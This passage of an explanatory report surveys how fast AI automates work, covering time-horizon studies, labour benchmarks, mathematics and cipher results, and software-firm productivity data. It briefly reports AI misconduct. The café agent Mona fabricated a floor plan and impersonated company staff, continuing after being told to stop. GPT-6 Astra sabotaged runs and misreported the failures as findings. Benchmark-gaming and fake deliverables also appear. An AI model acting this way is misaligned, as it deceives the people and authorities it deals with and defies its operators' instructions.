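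Employers may need much more than 90% success before they stop checking the work. Going from 90% to 99% means raising the log-odds of success by 2.4, which would take nearly six years at the MIT pace, a little over two years with METR's slope of 1.08, and about 15 months with GPT-5's slope. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

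Automation could be abrupt even if the curve is flat. The yearly gain determines how fast AI improves, while the slope affects how closely its progress on short and long tasks coincides. If the MIT curve stayed flat but the yearly gain rose to 1.88, then for nearly every task length, AI would go from failing at most text-based tasks to succeeding at most of them within about the same two to three years. That would be a more abrupt change across the economy than under a steep curve, where AI would succeed at longer tasks later than at shorter ones.

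AI agents have recently improved at close to that pace on some real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks assigned by the company's staff rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is a gain of about 1.8 in log-odds a year, enough to go from 10% to 90% in 2.4 years. But staff may have changed which tasks they delegated as the agents improved, and seven months is a short period to extrapolate from. Success also varied greatly by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

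### Why the two curves differ

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations for why their curve is much flatter than METR's. One is that METR's data include tasks that take only seconds, which models almost always get right, while the MIT study has few comparable tasks. This explains little of the difference, since dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data reduced its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99.

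Errors in task times would also flatten the curve, because some tasks marked as long would be short, and vice versa. MIT's raters guessed the times, while METR mostly measured them. To test this, Mertens and colleagues started with METR's slope and added increasingly large random errors to the times in their own data. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical error was a factor of 5.5, an error they consider implausibly large. Smaller errors could still explain part of the gap.

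The two studies also combine results from many models, so Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each model in their study. With few exceptions, these curves were no steeper than the combined one, and all were much flatter than METR's. Large models had a steeper curve (0.32) than small ones (0.23) because their advantage was greatest on short tasks.

Rating errors could also make success appear to fall less with task length than it really does. Suppose models succeed on 80% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, but raters misjudge one answer in four. The raters would then accept 65% of answers to the short tasks and 45% of answers to the long ones, which halves the difference. Mertens and colleagues excluded careless raters and had to replace about 43% of the data they first collected. They think the remaining noise is unlikely to affect the results much, but experienced workers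 can still disagree about whether a manager would accept a piece of writing.

Mertens and colleagues favour the explanation that the tasks differ. METR's tasks usually have a definite result, such as finding a subtle bug, while many office tasks have a range of acceptable answers. The researchers suggest that a curve gets steeper when longer tasks contain longer chains of steps that must all go right. The slopes for different groups of occupations are roughly consistent with this. Personal care and service had the steepest slope, at 0.39, while about half of the groups showed no statistically significant fall in success as tasks got longer.

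But subject matter alone can't explain the gap. Computer and mathematical occupations, the group closest to METR's tasks, had a slope of only 0.29 in the MIT study. Their tasks took about 20 hours on average, yet each model had to answer in no more than 700 words. That is too short to contain a large program, so a model could at most describe how to build one. A plan for a 20-hour project may be as easy to write as a plan for a two-hour one, even though far more can go wrong in carrying out the longer project.

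Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should have hurt models most on long tasks, which would make the curve steeper, and note that 84% of answers were under 600 words. But their prompts included all the relevant information, and the models didn't have to open files, use software or ask anyone a question. An agent can lose track of a long project at these steps, so leaving them out probably makes long tasks look easier than they are.

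Murray reports in *How will AI automation hit* that Mertens also warned against concluding from a 60% success rate that employers could or should hand 60% of tasks to AI now. In a real workplace, the information a model needs may be incomplete or hard to bring together.

The kind of task may also explain the difference in pace. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use the results to train models. The same is true of METR's main tasks but not of many of the written answers in the MIT study, so models may have improved more slowly at those for reasons unrelated to length.

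### Averages and individual tasks

Both curves describe the average success rate on tasks of a given length. That average can rise smoothly even if each task becomes automatable suddenly. Suppose a thousand tasks each go from certain failure to certain success overnight, on dates spread evenly over ten years. The average rises by ten percentage points a year, but anyone doing just one of those tasks sees a sudden change.

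METR's results fall between this extreme and steady improvement on every task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each model in the MIT study answered a scenario once, so the data can't show how consistent the models were.

The transition times of two to eleven years may therefore be too long for a particular task. If the bookkeeping company needs to import one kind of bank statement, a new model might succeed every time where the previous one always failed. A job made up of many different tasks should change more gradually, unless the tasks all need the same missing capability and a single release supplies it.

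## Where AI took over quickly and where it did not

A freelance client pays for a finished product, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, and can refuse one that is only partly right. The Remote Labor Index applies this standard to AI agents. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the freelancer's work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

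Three trained evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects, or 6 of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, or 38 projects. Opus 4.8 came next with 8.3%.

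In log-odds, that is a gain of about 2 in eight months, or 3 a year, faster than any of the rates in the previous section. At that pace, agents would succeed on half the projects by early 2027. But the testers also gave the newer agents more help. The budget per project rose from $30 to as much as $150, and agents got up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised their work before they submitted it. The Center for AI Safety doesn't report how much of the gain came from better models.

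Agents' success rate on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, and may even rise slightly. Agents fail at some work that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The MIT study also found that success barely changed with task length, but its models only had to write short answers. Agents on the index have to deliver the whole product, so short answers may not be the main reason for the MIT result. Pass rates on the index are so low, though, that a moderate slope would be hard to detect.

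### Office documents

OpenAI's GDPval tests more ordinary office work. Epoch AI describes it as 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations that produce work such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. Another expert then ranks the model's work against a professional's without knowing which is which.

At the launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. In blind tests on 220 tasks, graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By July 2026, 80,000 Hours reported, graders preferred the professional's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. These graders were AI models, and people might have been harsher. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the professionals' work, so the models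 had improved.

The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, compares models with one another and no longer with people. It uses Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and a cheaper reference model has a fixed rating of 1600. By the usual Elo formula, Opus 5.5 should win about 82% of comparisons with the reference model. Its rating could keep rising even if a good accountant still did better work.

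Fable 5 matched or beat professionals more than 95% of the time on GDPval and 15.8% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests use different graders, and the index includes many 3D models, videos and architectural drawings, which agents handle worse than text and spreadsheets. The work in both tests is also easier than in a real job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession's work.

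In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their own organisation's work, including graphic design and research planning. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have sent all of the work back if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

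Hong and colleagues had already removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates this task in its daily work.

Scores also depend heavily on who chooses the tasks. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) picked difficult work from 11 fields where they expect AI to earn the most, including chip design, law and finance. The best model scored 12% in November. AA-Briefcase gives models a month of office work and thousands of disorganised files, and 80,000 Hours reports that Fable completed everything a task required only about 3% of the time.

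### A shop, a café and a public event

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put AI systems in charge of a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. 80,000 Hours described the results in July 2026. The café's manager, an AI system called Mona, hired two baristas, managed them over Slack, and arranged electricity and broadband. It usually ordered the day's food and coffee, but sometimes missed the deadline, leaving the café with nothing to sell. It also bought 120 eggs, which the café had no way to cook.

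Some of Mona's mistakes were more serious. It invented the café's floor plan in an application for outdoor seating. It pretended to be an Andon Labs employee to get an alcohol licence, and after the company told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name. In two months the café sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries, and its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

Luna, which runs on Claude, manages the San Francisco shop. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handled daily operations decently but almost entirely neglected long-term strategy. Neither business had a similar human-run business to compare it with, and most new cafés fail anyway, so the losses are weak evidence about how far AI is from matching a human manager. Mistakes such as making up a floor plan are better evidence, since few human managers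 would make them.

In another experiment, the AI Village, groups of agents carry out public projects. They raised $2,000 for charity and held an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. Earlier agents often lost track of what they were doing. Newer ones manage more but spend too much time planning. 80,000 Hours says AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" at this kind of work. Nobody has found a way to measure whether the gap between AI's performance on clearly defined tasks and on messy ones is growing or shrinking.

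### Mathematics, ciphers and old video games

Some fields changed within months. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that by September the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes a proof, released by OpenAI on November 24, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The exponent measures how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size, and many researchers had expected it to be 2.

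Ten days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). This came about seven months after the unit distance result. AI also changed ordinary mathematical work, and by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from it, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026).

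AI has not taken over everything mathematicians do. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medalists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians also choose worthwhile questions and explain why an answer matters, and a proof checker can't assess either.

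Progress on historical ciphers was even faster. In *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026), AFP reported that people using general-purpose models had solved dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, took six hours to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals with GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped people solve most of the list since mid-September. These solutions came within about a month, though some of the texts had gone unsolved for several centuries.

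Reconstructing the source code of a commercial video game from the finished program used to take teams of hobbyists years. In March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research noted that AI seemed especially good at building replacements for existing software. By October, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild whole games, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026). On October 15, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The change was obvious within about seven months of Greenblatt's remark, though nobody seems to have measured how much faster the work now goes.

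These reports come from people who noticed a dramatic change. People rarely report on fields where someone tried AI and little happened, so we can't judge from these cases how common rapid change is.

### Judging research proposals

AI has progressed much more slowly at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal from each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). Two scored near chance and one below it.

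With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses at random would often score anywhere from 40% to 60%. The test therefore can't show that the newer models had become worse, and even the original best score might be partly luck. But the test shows no sign of improvement during three months in which AI was solving famous mathematical problems. The model in Wang's title belongs to the same family as the one Church used on the Napoleonic letter. A lack of general ability therefore doesn't convincingly explain the low score.

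### Cheap automatic checking

The usual explanation is that AI advances fastest where a computer can easily check the result. A computer can test a cipher key by checking whether it produces readable French, although very short messages can have several readable solutions. A hobbyist rebuilding a game can compile the new code and compare it with the original program, which TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) gives as the reason the work suits AI agents. Software such as Lean can check every step of a proof once someone has written it in a formal language. Research proposals have no comparable test, and even experts often disagree about them.

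| Work | How anyone can tell whether it is good | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Historical ciphers | The text becomes readable | Most of one list solved in about a month |
| Video game source code | The rebuilt program matches the original | Years of team work became feasible for hobbyists with AI by October 2026 |
| Mathematics | Experts or proof-checking software verify the proof | Several major open problems solved from May to December 2026 |
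| Office documents | Experts or AI models compare them | From 48% to over 95% as good as a professional's in ten months, with different graders |
| Freelance projects | People inspect the finished product | From 2.5% to 15.8% acceptable in eight months |
| Running a café or shop | Profit, after months | Both lost money |
| Judging research proposals | Experts give opinions and often disagree | No clear progress from August to November 2026 |

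*Speed of change in seven kinds of work and the ways of checking the results.*

Greenblatt explains on the Redwood Research blog that AI benefits in two ways when its work is easy to check. During training, developers can reward successful attempts automatically. When the model does real work, it can write its own tests and keep correcting its mistakes until the tests pass. Greenblatt thinks the second benefit is larger. In his experience, AI does much worse on tasks that developers can check in training but the model can't easily check while working. He sees a much smaller further drop when developers can't easily check the results either.

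He tried this on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years, after spending an hour or two writing instructions. The AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one case, the result roughly matched or beat a commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The AI often made poor decisions about what to do next, but it could keep going and fix the consequences.

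Greenblatt also gave the AI an AI research task whose results were just as easy to check. It made only about a week of progress, because it was bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to try. A test can show that an idea has failed without suggesting a better one. Models also have to use the checks they have, and most barely did in Mechanize's emulator experiment.

The Alignment Forum reader thought such projects went well because they were easy to divide. With a finished program to copy, the reader explained, a person can take one failing test, see how the original behaves, fix the fault and leave the rest to someone else. The reader guessed that such a project needs only a few days or a week of continuous work at a time, rather than months or years. Greenblatt thought this might be right, but answered that AI could still achieve a great deal this way because models can pick up a project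 very quickly from clear written notes.

Rebuilding a game is both easy to check and easy to divide, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. The unit distance result is more informative. 80,000 Hours reports that the model used an ordinary chain of reasoning, without mathematical software. It listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and worked through them until one succeeded. It had no automatic test for wrong steps, so it had to judge its own reasoning. Judging a proof was probably easier than judging a business strategy, because each step of a proof is either valid or not.

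Commercial interest is another possible cause. AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, partly because programmers are expensive and partly because better coding helps their own research. That may explain some of the progress in rebuilding software, but it can't explain the progress on ciphers, for which there is hardly any market.

The checking explanation fits GDPval least well. No program can tell whether a report is good, yet models improved very quickly at producing office documents. The few early successes on the Remote Labor Index were also mostly in logos, sound effects and report writing, none of which has an automatic test. Developers have a huge number of finished examples to train on, and the client's brief contains nearly everything a model needs. Easy checking therefore seems to help a lot, and may be the best single predictor of rapid progress, but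 AI can also improve quickly without it.

### How much knowledge work is easy to check

Nobody appears to have measured what share of knowledge work has results that a computer can check easily. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* provides a related measure by matching 29 AI benchmarks with the US government's list of work tasks. It finds that the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. They cover at least one task in 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations.

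The 5% figure could be far from the share of work that is easy to check. People or AI models grade the results in many benchmarks, so a task can be on the map without an automatic test. The map also leaves out benchmarks on which AI already scores near the maximum, and many checkable tasks have no public benchmark. Mercor supplies experts who help AI companies train and test models, so it benefits if companies think most work still lacks a good test.

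Within one job, some tasks are much easier to check than others. When the engineer at the bookkeeping company imports a bank statement, a program can confirm that the opening balance plus all the payments equals the closing balance, but not that customers will like how the software handles duplicate payments. AI might take over the import code within a few months and make little difference to Monday's meeting. The job would change abruptly only if AI became able to do the rest of it at nearly the same time.

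### Whether AI judges could remove the limit

If a good AI judge could replace the automatic test, developers could train models on almost any work that a person can assess. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened the finished files in the proper applications and decided whether a client would accept the work. The Center had adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it accepted newer models' work far too often. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%.

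In one project, GPT-5.5 redesigned a bathroom. Its picture of the finished room looked good, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice this, which requires the same computer skills that agents lack when they do the work. A model trained against a judge without those skills might learn to produce more convincing fakes.

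The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, which may be enough for some kinds of training, where developers mainly need to know which of several attempts is better. The critic that reviews each agent's work before submission has also improved the results, although it is itself an AI agent. Judges like these could speed up progress wherever careful review of the finished product reveals its faults. They will be less useful for choosing research projects until models can beat chance on a test like *TASTE*.

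They would also struggle with work whose results take months to appear. Inspecting Mona's café in the first week would not show whether it will make a profit. Developers can get a faster answer from a simulation such as Vending-Bench 2, in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. Within a year, the best models went from finishing with about $1,000 to finishing with about $10,000, and the test's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000. But according to 80,000 Hours, the best strategy seems to be to talk suppliers into providing stock almost for free and sell only items with very high margins, such as family-sized bags of Doritos. A model could learn to do this perfectly and still be unable to run the café.

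## What happened in software companies

Software engineers have handed more of their work to AI than almost any other profession, and they leave detailed records of what they do. Economists can therefore see how a whole job changes after AI takes over the part that is easiest to check. The most detailed study so far is *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). It uses data from Jellyfish, a company that helps software firms track their engineering teams' activity. The August 2026 version covers about 300 million events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The events include code changes, project tasks and calendar meetings, so Chen and Stratton could follow a piece of work from the first line of code to the finished feature.

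Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, which relies on firms adopting AI at different times, to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those years. Suppose the bookkeeping company adopts coding agents in March and goes from finishing 100 tasks a month to 120. Over the same months, a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 108. The bookkeeping company would probably have gained about eight tasks anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is 12 tasks a month. Chen and Stratton made this kind of comparison across many firms and adoption dates.

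The method works only if both firms would have followed similar trends without AI. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay purchases by amounts that have little to do with a firm's growth. But better managers might approve new tools sooner and also improve their firms in other ways. The estimates average over everyone at a firm, including engineers who rarely use the tools, so frequent users may gain more.

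Coding assistants, which suggest code as an engineer types or answer questions in a chat window, had small effects, and agents had larger ones. After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are sets of changes that colleagues review before they are added to the product. Reviews also took longer, a larger share of the code changes needed revision, and reviewers left more comments.

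Yet the firms did not complete significantly more work. Chen and Stratton's estimates rule out a rise of more than 12% in completed tasks, where a task counts as complete only when its code is running in the product. This count would miss some of the gain if agents had led firms to take on bigger tasks, so Chen and Stratton also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average. They also found no significant effect on employment. Their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total staff, but they are less precise for engineers, whose numbers could have fallen by as much as 13.8%.

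In November, Chen and Stratton published a new version with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data up to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Completed tasks | No significant rise, at most +12% | +14%, borderline significant |

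*Estimated effects of coding agents in two versions of Chen and Stratton's study.*

The new estimate for completed tasks is above the upper limit in the August version, so firms probably finish somewhat more work with agents. The estimate may have risen because agents improved, because firms learned to use them, or because Chen and Stratton changed the sample of firms. The main finding still holds, since completed tasks rose only about a third as much as lines of code.

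### Why review slowed down

In Chen and Stratton's model, reviewers receive more pull requests because of agents, and each one needs more correction. Firms respond by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. In the November version, labour spent on coding fell by 23% and labour spent on review rose by 43%. Pull requests still waited 60% longer for a review to start, and the review took 59% longer.

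These delays may exaggerate the extra work. If reviewers did 43% more work on 36% more pull requests, they did only about 5% more work on each. A review can stay open much longer because the reviewer keeps leaving it for other work.

Firms can't easily solve the problem by hiring. Woodruff points out that 83% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Reviewers seem to be catching the extra faults, since bug reports per developer did not rise significantly. But the study has no data on outages, and firms that pay to analyse their engineering may be more disciplined than most.

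Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, software output rises by 58% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341%, or about 35% a year. Because review is the bottleneck, it is hard to predict output from improvements in coding alone.

The slow reviews may have a cause other than worse code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) finds that in popular open-source projects, agents' pull requests contain signs of security problems no more often than people's, and need no more later repair per line. But pull requests from Claude Code were about eight times the median size of those in the other groups and waited longer for a first review, so reviewers may be slow because the changes are big. People may also have given the agents unusually clear and limited tasks, which would make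 the code look better than it would on harder work.

The extra code may also be less valuable. Harjot Gill, who runs the AI code review company CodeRabbit, told VentureBeat that product managers used to screen ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now, he said, anyone can turn an idea into code, and reviewers have to do the screening. If he is right, faster review would let through more features that few customers want. Gill has a commercial interest in the problem because his company sells faster review.

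Another possibility is that reviewing habits are changing everywhere, with or without agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends. Reviews at Chen and Stratton's firms became slower and more thorough, and their comparison with firms that hadn't adopted agents already allows for trends that affect everyone. The results probably differ because a company has to keep its product working for paying customers, while volunteers on a public project may have less time to check each change.

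### From a line of code to a release

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found much larger gains in coding among individual developers, and a similar loss of those gains at later stages. The study covered more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. The researchers matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many people who appear not to use AI may now be using it privately.

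Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code. They saved 2.8 times as many changes, worked on 1.5 times as many projects, and published only 1.3 times as many releases. The coding gains are far larger than those Chen and Stratton found, probably in part because these developers chose to use the tools themselves, while Chen and Stratton studied whole firms that bought them.

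Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in general. Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that, at an elasticity of 0.25, doing half of a process in unlimited quantity would raise its output by only 26%. In a review of *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the blogger muratbuffalo (2026) doubts that software development works like a production line, since one saved change can easily affect fifty files, but accepts that the pattern points to human gatekeeping and coordination in the later stages.

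Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number had risen broadly since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Many of the new apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find the good ones. The study leaves out software that companies build for business customers or for their own use. A single new feature in such software might save a lot of work without appearing in any app store.

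### Trials with and without AI

Experiments can avoid the problem that keen users of AI differ from everyone else. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks they intended to do, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought it had made them faster. According to METR, their estimates of the time AI saved were 40 percentage points too high on average.

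The result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their projects very well. It soon went out of date. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that citing it three months later would be a mistake, because the newer models needed much less guidance. The participant also held back important or daunting tasks to avoid doing them without AI, so the trial may have missed some of the work where AI helped most.

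Selection bias became a much worse problem when METR repeated the experiment, starting in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now seemed to shorten tasks by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were also compatible with a small slowdown. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

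METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but the experiment can't show how much larger. Developers may refuse to work without a tool because it saves them time, or because they find the work tedious without it. In the first trial, developers liked the tools even when they worked more slowly with them, so the second explanation should be taken seriously.

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) gave a language model 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. The model estimated how long each task would have taken an engineer without AI. The staff appeared to have done these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast. The figures don't cover work they did without the agent, and people tend to use an agent where they expect it to help.

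Surveys suggest a steadier and more modest gain. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and expected that to reach 2.5 by March 2027. But METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, so at least the first figure may be too high.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

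Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

Claude could write 90% of the code without people writing any less. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day, as she did in 2024, and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90%. In fact, Anthropic's engineers now write much less by hand and spend more time directing and reviewing. The share alone doesn't show this, because it depends on both how much code AI adds and how much people stop writing.

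The share of code written by AI also doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build, testing it and taking responsibility for it. An engineer who writes none of the code may still describe the feature in a sentence, reject the AI's first two attempts and decide that the third is good enough. Anthropic estimates that Claude led only 26% of the company's research and development work in August. At Google DeepMind, people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

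In July, METR (2026) estimated how much the output of Anthropic's researchers might have grown, based on the company's earlier figure of eight times as much code a day. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold gain (8^0.5). For a 45-fold increase in code, the same formula gives a 6.7-fold gain. METR assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before AI. The firms that Chen and Stratton studied give reason to doubt this, since they produced much more code but only a little more finished work. Anthropic's figure also rose from eight times to more than 45 within about a quarter. If Anthropic counted the same thing both times, such a fast rise makes it less likely that useful work grew as fast as code.

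### The change in November 2025

Many programmers remember late 2025 as when coding agents suddenly became good enough. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, dates the change to November, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which he considers especially important in combination with Claude Code. He quotes Willison, who thought a small improvement in the models had crossed "an invisible capability line" and made many harder coding problems solvable. Adam Tornhill, who had been programming for almost four decades, wrote his last code by hand at about that time, though he didn't realise it until later.

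Steady improvement in AI agents can change an engineer's habits suddenly. Suppose a task takes her 60 minutes by hand. Briefing an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes, and if the agent fails, she still has to do the task herself. When the agent succeeds 60% of the time, delegating takes 64 minutes on average (40 + 0.4 × 60), so she writes the code herself. At 70%, delegating takes 58 minutes, so she delegates every task of this kind. Her working day is now very different, but she saves only two minutes per task, compared with the 14 she would save at a 90% success rate.

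Engineers could therefore have experienced an abrupt change in late 2025 even though their firms' output rose gradually. The Christmas break probably made the change feel more abrupt. Fowler notes that people who had been too busy to experiment with AI had a couple of free weeks then, so many of them discovered several months of progress at once.

Epoch AI has data covering the change for 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. Three AI models estimated how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer working without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each working day.

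| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

*Share of days on which a Codex contributor's output would have taken an unaided engineer at least 12 or 24 hours, by AI models' estimates. The first and last quarters are incomplete.*

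The share of days with output equivalent to at least 24 hours of unaided work rose fivefold between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. This fits a sudden change in November, but counting only extreme days makes the change look bigger, because a moderate increase in typical output can make such days much more common. If the hours follow a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for durations, the two published shares imply that a typical day rose from about 3.8 hours of unaided work to 5.0 and then to 6.3 in the following quarter.

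Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The estimates also varied by model, and the highest for the median pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. These errors matter less for the trend in the estimates than for their size, unless agents have started to write longer code for the same result.

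### What engineers do all day

At companies that use agents heavily, engineers spend much of the day describing what they want, reading what the agents have written and deciding whether to trust it. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code, writing tests and tidying up old code rarely slowed her team down any more. O'Reilly reports that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks. Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, saw the same shift in her team after days of work with AI produced one enormous pull request.

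How much checking the work needs depends on what could go wrong. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a developer with no users, who can accept a good deal of risk, with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. The engineer at the bookkeeping company is closer to the team. She might now brief several agents on Tuesday morning, have the import code by lunch, and spend Wednesday checking how it handles duplicate payments. She still has to meet the customers on Monday and take the call at the weekend, which fits the prediction by Erdil and colleagues that engineers would keep the work around the code.

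Some researchers think that people should stop reviewing code as well. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now achieve every stated goal of code review more cheaply and quickly. He also argues that people who must approve all the code agents write can't keep up and provide little real assurance. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a CodeRabbit-sponsored survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

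If Monperrus is right, the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton measured could disappear quickly, and completed work could rise much faster than it has so far. But 79% of the firms in the November version of their study had already adopted AI review tools, and people still did most of the reviewing. The tools may not yet be good enough, or firms may want a person to be responsible for what they release. DX's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI* leaves open whether the loss between coding and shipping is a fundamental limit or organisations haven't adapted yet.

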